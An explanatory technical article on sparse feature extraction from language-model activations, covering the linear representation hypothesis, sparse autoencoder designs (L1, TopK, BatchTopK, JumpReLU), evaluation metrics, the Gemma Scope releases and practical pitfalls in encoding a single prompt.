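# Sparse features in language-model activations: how they are extracted and how they are arranged

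## Activations, features and directions

Sparse feature extraction is a family of methods for describing what a language model represents internally while it processes text. The model turns each piece of a prompt into long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything a person could name. The methods rewrite each list as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from thousands or millions, in the hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as French text or a closing bracket. They are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Researchers still disagree about how much the directions reflect the model rather than the method that found them, and about what it means when two directions are close together.

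The technique started with images. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph, using only a few patterns at a time. The patterns their algorithm learned resembled the edges and bars that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors can be meaningfully added and subtracted (king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen), which suggested that a direction can carry a meaning. Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, learned dictionaries of directions from a transformer's activations in 2021. In 2023 two groups did the same for language models with sparse autoencoders, small networks built for this purpose. The assumption that directions carry meanings is now called the "linear representation hypothesis". *A Survey on the Linear Representation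 Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that used the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

### From tokens to activation vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a convenient example because *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides sparse autoencoders for every one of its layers. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists the model's vocabulary as 256,128 entries, its depth as 26 layers and its width as 2,304, which is the length of the vector the model keeps for each token.

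The model begins by looking up a stored vector of 2,304 numbers for each token, the token's embedding. Each layer then adds two more vectors to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update, with some details such as normalisation left out, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l. The term a(l) comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f(l) comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and those scores give its prediction of the next token.

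The running vector is the **residual stream**. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes back by addition, and whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

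An **activation vector** is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one point in its computation. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has one vector of 2,304 numbers per token at each of 26 layers, so a 100-token prompt yields 2,600 activation vectors, or about six million numbers. The token "bank" starts from the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but a few layers later its vectors differ because attention has added different information from the context.

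### Why single numbers make poor units

There is little reason to expect each coordinate of an activation vector in the residual stream to have an interpretable meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but completely different coordinates. They therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

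In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model with a width of 1,280 and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They also trained versions of the model with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads or writes. These performed about as well as the original, so the model did not need its special coordinates. Their best guess is that Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, produces the extreme values as a side effect, but they do not consider this settled.

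The argument from rotation fails inside the feed-forward part of a layer, because a nonlinear function acts there on each number separately. Those numbers are the network's neurons, and some neurons, especially in image models, each respond to a single property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. One neuron might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. This is called **polysemanticity**, and because of it an observer can infer little from a neuron's firing about what the model has detected. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

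*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the habit of dismissing neurons as units of analysis. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that test subject-verb agreement ("The parents … are") and measured how few components could preserve its preference for the correct verb when they fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons preserved it almost perfectly, which made neurons comparable to sparse autoencoder units on this test. The number of components needed was roughly 100 times larger when they used the output of the feed-forward layer, after its final matrix has mixed the neurons together. A small set of neurons can therefore control a narrow grammatical behaviour. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, since any of the 200 may also fire on text that has nothing to do with verbs.

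### Features and latents

If neurons are the wrong unit, something else has to be the right one, and the usual word for it is "feature". Nobody has a definition that satisfies everyone. Elhage and colleagues go through three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*:

- Any function of the input. This lets in too much: "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two.
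- A property that humans understand. This shuts out whatever a network has discovered and people have not, for instance some unknown chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold.
- A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This is the one they had in mind while writing, and they admit that it is slightly circular.

For most purposes, a **feature** can be defined loosely as a property of the input that the model is thought to represent. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues suggest the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

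A **latent** is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active units at a time. Each latent has a direction and a rule for how strongly it activates on a given vector. Anyone can download and inspect a latent's parameters, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about the model. A latent may match a feature, but it may also activate on only some of the cases it seems to represent, or combine things that the model represents separately.

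Much of the literature uses "feature" for both latents and concepts. Lieberum and colleagues do too, although they also use the more careful phrase "seemingly interpretable features". The double use is harmless unless someone counts latents and reports the total as the number of concepts in the model.

### Directions, dot products and cosines

A direction is a vector whose length has been set to 1, so that only the way it points matters. To measure how much of a direction d an activation vector h contains, one takes the dot product, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results:

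d·h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + d₂₃₀₄h₂₃₀₄

A neuron in the next layer computes this same sum, with its own weights in place of d, before applying its nonlinear function. If a feature is stored as a direction, a later layer can therefore pick it out in a single step, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues give for expecting networks to store features this way.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine between two feature directions determines how cleanly a dot product can read either of them. Suppose h = 3a + 2b, with feature a present at strength 3 and feature b at strength 2. Reading along a gives

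a·h = 3 + 2(a·b)

If a and b are orthogonal, the answer is 3, which is correct. If the cosine between them is 0.02, the answer is 3.04, which is close enough for most purposes. If the cosine is 0.6, the answer is 4.2, which is misleading.

Two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's usually have a cosine close to zero. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 2,304 coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/2304. The cosine has a mean of zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.02. It is above 0.1 or below −0.1 in about two of every million pairs.

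This makes 0.02 the natural benchmark for "unrelated", but only for directions spread evenly over the whole space. Activation vectors are not spread evenly, because of their outlier coordinates. If two vectors share one coordinate that is 20 times the typical size of the rest, their cosine rises to about 0.15, seven standard deviations above chance, even if they have nothing else in common.

The phrase "the direction of a feature" is also ambiguous, because the vector a model adds to write a feature may not be the best vector for reading it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose writing directions overlap. In two dimensions, let "cat" be (1, 0) and "happy" be (0.6, 0.8), so that the cosine between them is 0.6. A token with "cat" at strength 3 and "happy" at strength 2 has the activation vector (4.2, 1.6). Reading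 along "cat" gives 4.2 instead of 3. Reading with (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to "happy", gives exactly 3. This correction works perfectly only if the writing directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

### The linear representation hypothesis, taken apart

Sparse autoencoders rest on a particular picture of activation vectors, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) puts it in one line:

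f(x) = A z(x)

Here x is the input and f(x) is the activation vector. The columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, and z(x) lists the strength of every feature. The strengths are nonnegative, and at most K of them are nonzero. The map from input to strengths can be arbitrarily complicated, but the map from strengths to activation vector must be linear.

The formula packs together four claims:

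- **One direction each.** Every feature has a single direction of its own.
- **Addition.** Several features together produce the sum of what each would produce alone.
- **Strength as coefficient.** A feature that is twice as strong contributes a vector twice as long.
- **Sparsity.** Only a few features are active on any one token.

Any one of these four claims could be false while the other three are true, though people often argue about the hypothesis as if it were a single claim.

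The claim that each feature has a single direction has the best-documented exceptions. Lee and colleagues list several, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it, though a circular feature could still add to other features and be active only rarely.

A feature can keep to one direction without its coefficient measuring how strongly the feature is present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes "presence-coding" features from "value-coding" ones, in which the position along the direction encodes a number such as a coordinate. If a direction encodes latitude, doubling the coefficient moves the place north rather than making latitude twice as present. A weaker relationship between coefficient and strength often holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors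 in Language Models* (2026) concludes that some features grow steadily along a direction over a useful range, though not in strict proportion.

Addition is harder to pin down, because whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, as Elhage and colleagues note. If a model has one direction for "red" and another for "square", but adds a further vector whenever it meets a red square, then addition fails unless "red square" counts as a third feature. Lee and colleagues describe a real case, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained with labels) were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling from its activations whether a disc was black or white, but accuracy reached 99 percent when the question was whether the disc was "mine" or "yours".

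Without sparsity, the formula would be almost trivial. Any 2,304 linearly independent directions can rebuild any activation vector in Gemma 2 2B exactly, usually with all 2,304 coefficients nonzero. This follows from algebra and would be true even of random numbers. Algebra does not guarantee that a sum of only 50 directions, with a different 50 on the next token, can rebuild the vector nearly as well.

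According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the claim that all features are linear, scalable and cleanly separated is almost certainly false for transformers. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weaker claim that some features are linear, since a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They would rather have each claim name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear read-out predicts it on that dataset with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance.

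That standard is sensible but narrow. A successful read-out shows that the information is available along some direction. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, as Lee and colleagues stress, and testing this requires intervening on the activations. A read-out for one feature also doesn't test sparsity, which concerns all the features at once. The theory is incomplete too, because the main proofs that training favours linear structure cover only a model's final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

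## How a sparse dictionary is learned from activations

In the formula f(x) = A z(x), the matrix of feature directions A and the list of strengths z(x) for each token cannot be observed. A sparse autoencoder estimates both from a large sample of activation vectors. It needs no labels because it is trained to reconstruct the vectors themselves. If it can reconstruct them well using a few directions at a time, researchers hope those directions are close to the ones the model uses.

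### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write h for an activation vector. The SAE first computes a sparse code z and then a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each latent has one row of W_enc, and the dot product of that row with h, plus a bias, is the latent's pre-activation. The function σ turns most pre-activations into zeros, and the remaining numbers are the latents' strengths. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of W_dec, its **decoder direction**, and the columns together form the **dictionary**. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results to a constant vector b_dec. An SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B has about seven latents per dimension, and each of its two matrices holds about 38 million numbers.

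The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent can read along one vector and write along another. That helps when directions overlap, as "cat" and "happy" did in the earlier example.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, collect its activation vectors and adjust the SAE's weights by gradient descent to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

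The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Without the second term, an SAE could reconstruct activations exactly but trivially, with about 2,304 latents active on every Gemma 2 2B token.

The two terms conflict. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making the codes sparser typically makes the reconstruction worse. Most work on SAE design since 2023 has tried to improve this trade-off, mainly through the choice of σ and S.

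### The L1 penalty, unit length and shrinkage

Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, known as L0. Gradient descent cannot reduce this count directly, because the count has no useful gradient: it stays the same when a strength falls from 3 to 2.9. The first SAEs for language models therefore used the sum of the strengths, called the L1 norm, as S(z). For σ they used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Using the L1 norm assumes that total strength is a fair substitute for the number of active latents, although one latent at strength 6 receives the same penalty as six latents at strength 1.

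The L1 penalty can be reduced without making the activations any sparser. Halving a latent's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder column leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged, but halves that latent's penalty. Repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small. The usual fix is to rescale every decoder column to length 1 after each training step. This also makes the strengths easy to interpret, because a latent's strength then equals the length of the vector it adds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the lengths vary and multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

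A second problem survives this fix. Suppose an activation vector is exactly 3d and the dictionary contains a latent with decoder direction d. The loss is then

(3 − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the best strength is 2.5, so the reconstruction is a sixth too short even though the direction is perfect. This is called shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured it by keeping each vector's set of active latents and re-optimising only their strengths. In SAEs trained with L1 the strengths rose on average. The correction closed only part of the gap to the better method they were proposing, so L1 training must also produce worse directions or pick worse sets of latents.

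### Fixing the number of active latents

Gao and colleagues proposed TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the others to zero. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, with no penalty on large strengths, so there is no shrinkage. The researcher also chooses L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it.

TopK assumes that every token carries the same number of features. Gao and colleagues list this among its limitations, and would rather constrain the average number across tokens. They also found that TopK SAEs overfit to the k used in training. Reconstruction became substantially worse when they let many more latents through after training.

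Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token separately. With 4,096 tokens in a batch and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps the 131,072 largest pre-activations wherever they occur. In the trained SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Very few latents were active on the marker that opens every text, which carries little information.

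BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token, and it ranks the pre-activations of all latents and tokens together as if they shared a common scale. A token's code also depends on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward when analysing a single prompt. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, the smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. This method is still used, for instance in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

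Both methods also implicitly assume that the codes of different tokens are independent draws from one distribution. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the statistical model that BatchTopK training implies and finds this assumption in it. Real text violates it, because a passage about bridges tends to stay about bridges for a while.

### A learned threshold for each latent

Rajamanoharan and colleagues start from a different observation. A latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low when the feature is absent, but low does not always mean negative. ReLU lets the small positive values through as false alarms. Lowering the bias removes them, but it takes the same amount off every genuine strength. Their **JumpReLU** function gives each latent i its own threshold θᵢ:

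zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

where pᵢ is the pre-activation. With a threshold of 0.8, a pre-activation of 0.7 becomes 0 and a pre-activation of 3 stays 3. The penalty is λ times L0 itself, so an active latent costs λ however strong it is, and in the example above the best strength is now the correct 3.

The thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change in θᵢ almost always leaves the loss on any single activation vector unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many vectors does change, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few vectors whose pre-activations were just above the old one. For each of those vectors, the reconstruction becomes less accurate and the sparsity penalty falls by λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from the vectors whose pre-activations lie in a narrow window around the threshold, a technique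 known as a straight-through estimator. The threshold settles where a latent that barely fires reduces the reconstruction error by λ on average.

JumpReLU treats each feature as either present or absent, with a separate cutoff for each latent. The number of active latents can vary freely, but one cannot set the average (L0) in advance. Bussmann and colleagues consider this a major drawback because reaching a chosen L0 takes several expensive training runs with different values of λ.

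Each group found its own method at or near the top. Gao and colleagues found TopK the best overall. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK and often slightly better, and people judged randomly chosen latents of both kinds about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting. The case against L1 seems solid, but the ranking of the later methods seems unsettled. After training, BatchTopK is in any case a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold.

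### Measuring quality

Researchers usually report three numbers for an SAE. **L0** is the average number of active latents per token. The **fraction of variance unexplained** (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with that of a trivial method that always outputs the mean activation vector h̄:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation. The **rise in prediction loss** is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when ĥ replaces h.

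An SAE can leave less variance unexplained than another and still raise the prediction loss more, because the model may depend heavily on a direction that accounts for little variance. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of the same design, with 32 active latents, on several models. On Llama 3.2 3B, the SAE left 30 percent of the variance unexplained and raised the prediction loss by 0.35. On Gemma 2 2B, it left 21 percent unexplained but raised the loss by 1.48.

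Prediction loss can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. Researchers often report it as the share of loss recovered, where 0 percent is the result of replacing the activation vectors with zeros. Putting zeros in the residual stream damages a model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 98.2 percent. They preferred a stricter comparison, with models trained using less computing power. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power.

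Even perfect scores would not show that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could store a separate latent for every possible vector and reconstruct everything with one active latent, yet contain no structure. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that the underlying difficulty is the lack of ground truth. Researchers do not have a list of the features a language model really uses.

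### The scaling work of 2024 and the problem of dead latents

In 2023 Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on models that people use. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. On average fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each SAE explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One latent in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, and weaker ones occur on similar bridges and other monuments, among other things. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text.

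Many of the latents were dead, however, which Templeton and colleagues define as staying inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, leaving about 12 million of its 34 million latents working. A latent dies when its pre-activation becomes negative on every vector in the data. Its output and gradient are then always zero, so ordinary training can't revive it.

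A month later Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7 percent of its latents were dead, compared with as many as 90 percent in tests without countermeasures. To keep latents alive, they gave each one the same starting vector in the encoder as in the decoder, so that it begins by responding to the direction it writes. They also added a loss term that trains a few hundred dead latents to rebuild whatever the active latents missed, which gives the dead latents a gradient again.

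Both groups found that results improve predictably with scale. In Templeton and colleagues' runs, the loss fell roughly as a power of the computing budget. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for reconstruction error, but their curves fitted much better with an added constant, which represents error that no number of latents would remove. They suggest this error may remain because activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise. They also found that a larger language model needs a larger SAE to reach the same error.

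The scaling worked as engineering, but it did less to show that the dictionaries were complete or that each latent had a single meaning. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of activations sampled at random, rather than chosen for their strength, do not yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

### Choosing what to rebuild

Most SAEs are trained on activations from one place in one layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream at the middle layer, partly because they expected abstract features there and partly because the stream is narrower than the layer of neurons, so an SAE on it takes less compute. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they hoped to find many features before the model specialises in predicting the next token. Both choices were reasonable guesses. The site within the layer matters as much as the depth.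 An SAE on the residual stream describes everything the model has accumulated for a token, while an SAE on the output of an attention or feed-forward part describes only what that part adds.

Using a separate SAE for each layer is inefficient because a feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers may appear as ten unrelated latents in ten dictionaries. An SAE also describes the model's state at one point but not how the model computed it. Several variants address one or both problems by changing what the latents have to reconstruct.

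A **transcoder** reads the input of a feed-forward part and rebuilds its output, so its latents together approximate a step of the model's computation. When the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers are linear, which makes it much easier to trace one latent's influence on another. A skip transcoder adds a learned matrix from input to output to represent the linear part of the step, leaving the latents to represent the rest.

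A **crosscoder** rebuilds the activation vectors of several layers from a single sparse code. Each latent has one strength but a separate decoder direction for every layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a clearly lower loss, but it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. The decoder directions of most latents changed substantially from layer to layer. Crosscoders also work across different versions of a model, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through snapshots taken during training.

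Crosscoders may not find features that span layers. *fmxcoders* reports that, on average, only one or two layers effectively drive the activation of a standard crosscoder latent, even though the latent looks widely distributed because its decoder directions have similar lengths across layers.

The **multi-layer SAE** of Lawson and colleagues is simpler. It is an ordinary SAE trained on the vector from each layer as a separate example, so it rebuilds one vector at a time and uses the same directions at every layer. For a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Features whose directions change between layers would explain the result, because a fixed dictionary would represent a rotated feature with a different latent. But the pattern remained much the same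 when Lawson and colleagues applied a learned correction for the differences between layers.

### Gemma Scope 2

The most detailed example of current practice is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, while its predecessor covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B but only some layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports more than 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data in total, and describes the suite as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to date.

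In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) select four layers in each model, about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through.

| Type | Layers | Number of latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| SAEs at three sites | four selected | 16k, 64k, 256k; also 1m for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Skip and plain transcoders | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
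| Skip and plain transcoders | four selected | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | four selected, jointly | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1m | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B only) | all, jointly | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps rebuild the feed-forward outputs of that layer and later ones. Each latent in the crosscoders is similarly restricted to reading from a single layer and rebuilding only that layer and later ones, so it can't use later information to describe an earlier state.

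All the SAEs use JumpReLU, with a change that answers Bussmann and colleagues' complaint. In place of λ times L0, the penalty is proportional to

(L0 − L0*)²

where L0* is the target. If the target is 100, the penalty pushes an SAE with 120 active latents down and one with 80 up. A second penalty acts on latents that fire too often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that TopK and JumpReLU both produce a few latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens and are harder to interpret. With an aggressive version of the new penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated such latents entirely. The training also uses the Matryoshka technique, which orders the latents so that the early ones can reconstruct the vector by themselves.

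Activation vectors can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, so the same λ could have a strong effect in one layer and almost none in another. Training therefore divides all the vectors from a site by a fixed number s that makes their average squared length 1. Users don't need to repeat the division, because the released weights include biases and thresholds already multiplied by s. This scaling leaves both matrices and all the directions unchanged. Strengths are then in the model's original units, so a strength of 50 may be large in one layer and ordinary in another.

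McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base models' SAEs further on conversations. The prompts came from two public collections of user messages, and the Gemma models generated the answers. Earlier work at DeepMind had indicated that most latents carry over from base to chat models. Starting from the base SAE makes the two dictionaries easy to compare latent by latent, but it may also favour latents that resemble the old ones over new ones that only the chat model needs. For a few SAEs, they added a short final phase that also penalises changes in the model's predictions, so that the latents favour what the model uses over what only accounts for variance in the activations.

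The evaluation used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens. More latents and a higher L0 both improved reconstruction. FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but replacing the residual stream raised the prediction loss more than replacing an attention or feed-forward output. This is expected because everything the model has computed so far passes through the residual stream, while errors in an attention or feed-forward output affect only a single addition to it.

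To test interpretability, McDougall and colleagues showed a language model passages on which a latent fires and passages on which it does not, and had it write an explanation. A model then used the explanation to sort a shuffled list of passages by whether the latent fires on them. Rarely firing latents scored somewhat higher, and neither width nor L0 made much difference. Such scores deserve some caution, because an explanation that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an earlier automated method gave the explanation "stop" a high score. A sorting test would catch that mistake only if the list included other uses of "stop".

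## Extracting the features active on one prompt

With a trained SAE, listing the latents active on a prompt takes a few lines of code. Giving the SAE the right vectors and interpreting the list are harder. An SAE accepts any vector of the right length, so a vector from the wrong layer or with the wrong scale still produces a list of latents with plausible labels, and the error can't be detected from the list.

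### Recording the right vectors

The prompt has to be in the format the model was trained on. A base model takes plain text, but a chat model was trained on conversations in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and whose turn it is. Its developers publish a template that inserts these tokens. Without the template, a chat model may continue a question as if it were part of a document, and its activations will reflect that. It is also easy to end up with two start-of-text tokens, one from the template and one from the tokeniser.

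The next step is to choose an SAE. For the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend one with 64k or 256k latents and a "medium" L0, between 30 and 60. The activation must come from the same place in the model where that SAE was trained. In Gemma Scope, a residual-stream SAE for layer 12 reads the vector after the whole layer has added its output. Lieberum and colleagues number the layers from 0, so this is the thirteenth layer. The Transformers library puts the embedding at index 0 in its list of hidden states, so the right vector is at index 13. It is also easy to take the wrong vector for the attention SAEs, which read the joined outputs of the attention heads before the final matrix mixes them.

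*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) follows a typical procedure in its experiments on Gemma 2 2B. It runs documents of up to 1,024 tokens, each with its opening token, through the model and records the residual stream after layer 12. It then discards the vectors for the opening token and any padding.

The opening token should stay in the prompt, since the model relies on it, but it should be left out of any statistics. It acts as an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads attend to it when no other token is relevant, and its activation vector is far larger than the others. Lieberum and colleagues left it out of training, so the latent strengths their SAEs give for it mean little. These strengths can distort an average. Suppose a latent has a spurious strength of 3,000 on the first token of a 100-token prompt and is off everywhere else.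 Its average is 30, which ranks it above a latent with strength 20 on every token. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) exclude the opening token from their averages. They also leave it unchanged when they intervene on the model, because the effect of changing it would mostly come from damage to the attention sink.

In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the chat-template tokens that open the user's turn also have unusually large activation vectors, so Lieberum and colleagues skipped them when training SAEs on that model.

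The last thing to check is whether the activation vectors need rescaling. Some SAEs require the user to divide each vector by a constant first, but the Gemma Scope weights already account for this. Suppose a Gemma Scope latent has a dot product of 100 with the activation vector, a bias of −20 and a threshold of 10. Its pre-activation is 80, which is above the threshold, so the latent is active. If the user mistakenly divides the vector by 50, the dot product falls to 2, the pre-activation becomes −18 and the latent switches off. Most of the other latents will switch off too. If the user skips a division that an SAE needs, far too many latents will usually be active.

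### One vector, several codes

The encoder turns each activation vector into a sparse code. The same vector can have several such codes, so the one the encoder produces may not list the features the model used to make the vector.

Take a two-dimensional space and a dictionary with three decoder directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder simply takes the dot product of each direction with the activation vector. For the vector (3, 4) the scores are 3, 4 and 5. If the SAE keeps all three, the reconstruction is

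3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)

which is twice the input, because the third direction overlaps with the other two and the encoder has counted the same content twice. If the SAE keeps only the largest score, the reconstruction is 5(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly right. But strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions also give exactly (3, 4).

There are infinitely many exact codes, because the strengths 3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t and t rebuild the vector for any t from 0 to 5. The one-latent code (t = 5) is the sparsest by both measures: its L0 is 1 and its L1 norm is 5, compared with 2 and 7 for the two-latent code (t = 0). But the method favors the sparsest code whether or not it matches the features the model used. If the model had written one feature at strength 3 and another at strength 4, the sparsest code would contain a single feature that the model never used.

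The example also shows that an encoder can miss a good code. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would keep the scores 4 and 5 and output (3, 8), although two different codes with at most two active features reconstruct the activation exactly.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

A real encoder learns weights that can correct for some of the overlap, but not all of it. Suppose every activation vector contains just one of the three directions, at any strength. Comparing the vector with all three shows which one it is. But each latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE only computes a weighted sum, ax + by + c, and applies its own threshold. For the third latent to stay off for every positive multiple of (1, 0) and (0, 1), both a and b must be zero or negative. But then its pre-activation can't rise with the strength of (0.6, 0.8), the direction it is supposed to detect.

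TopK with k = 1 gets all these cases right because its latents compete, but competition alone did not help with k = 2. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a broader result about sparse signals with two or more features active at once. An encoder with one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover all the features, even when they are recoverable from the activation vector according to compressed sensing theory. The **amortisation gap** is how far the encoder's codes fall short of the best possible ones. The name refers to spreading the work of inference across inputs by training one encoder, rather than solving a new problem for each input.

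Sparse coding, the older method, solves a new problem for every input. One can combine the two methods by keeping the SAE's dictionary and searching for a better code for each vector. A simple search called matching pursuit takes the direction with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left. For (3, 4), it picks the third direction at strength 5 and stops because nothing is left.

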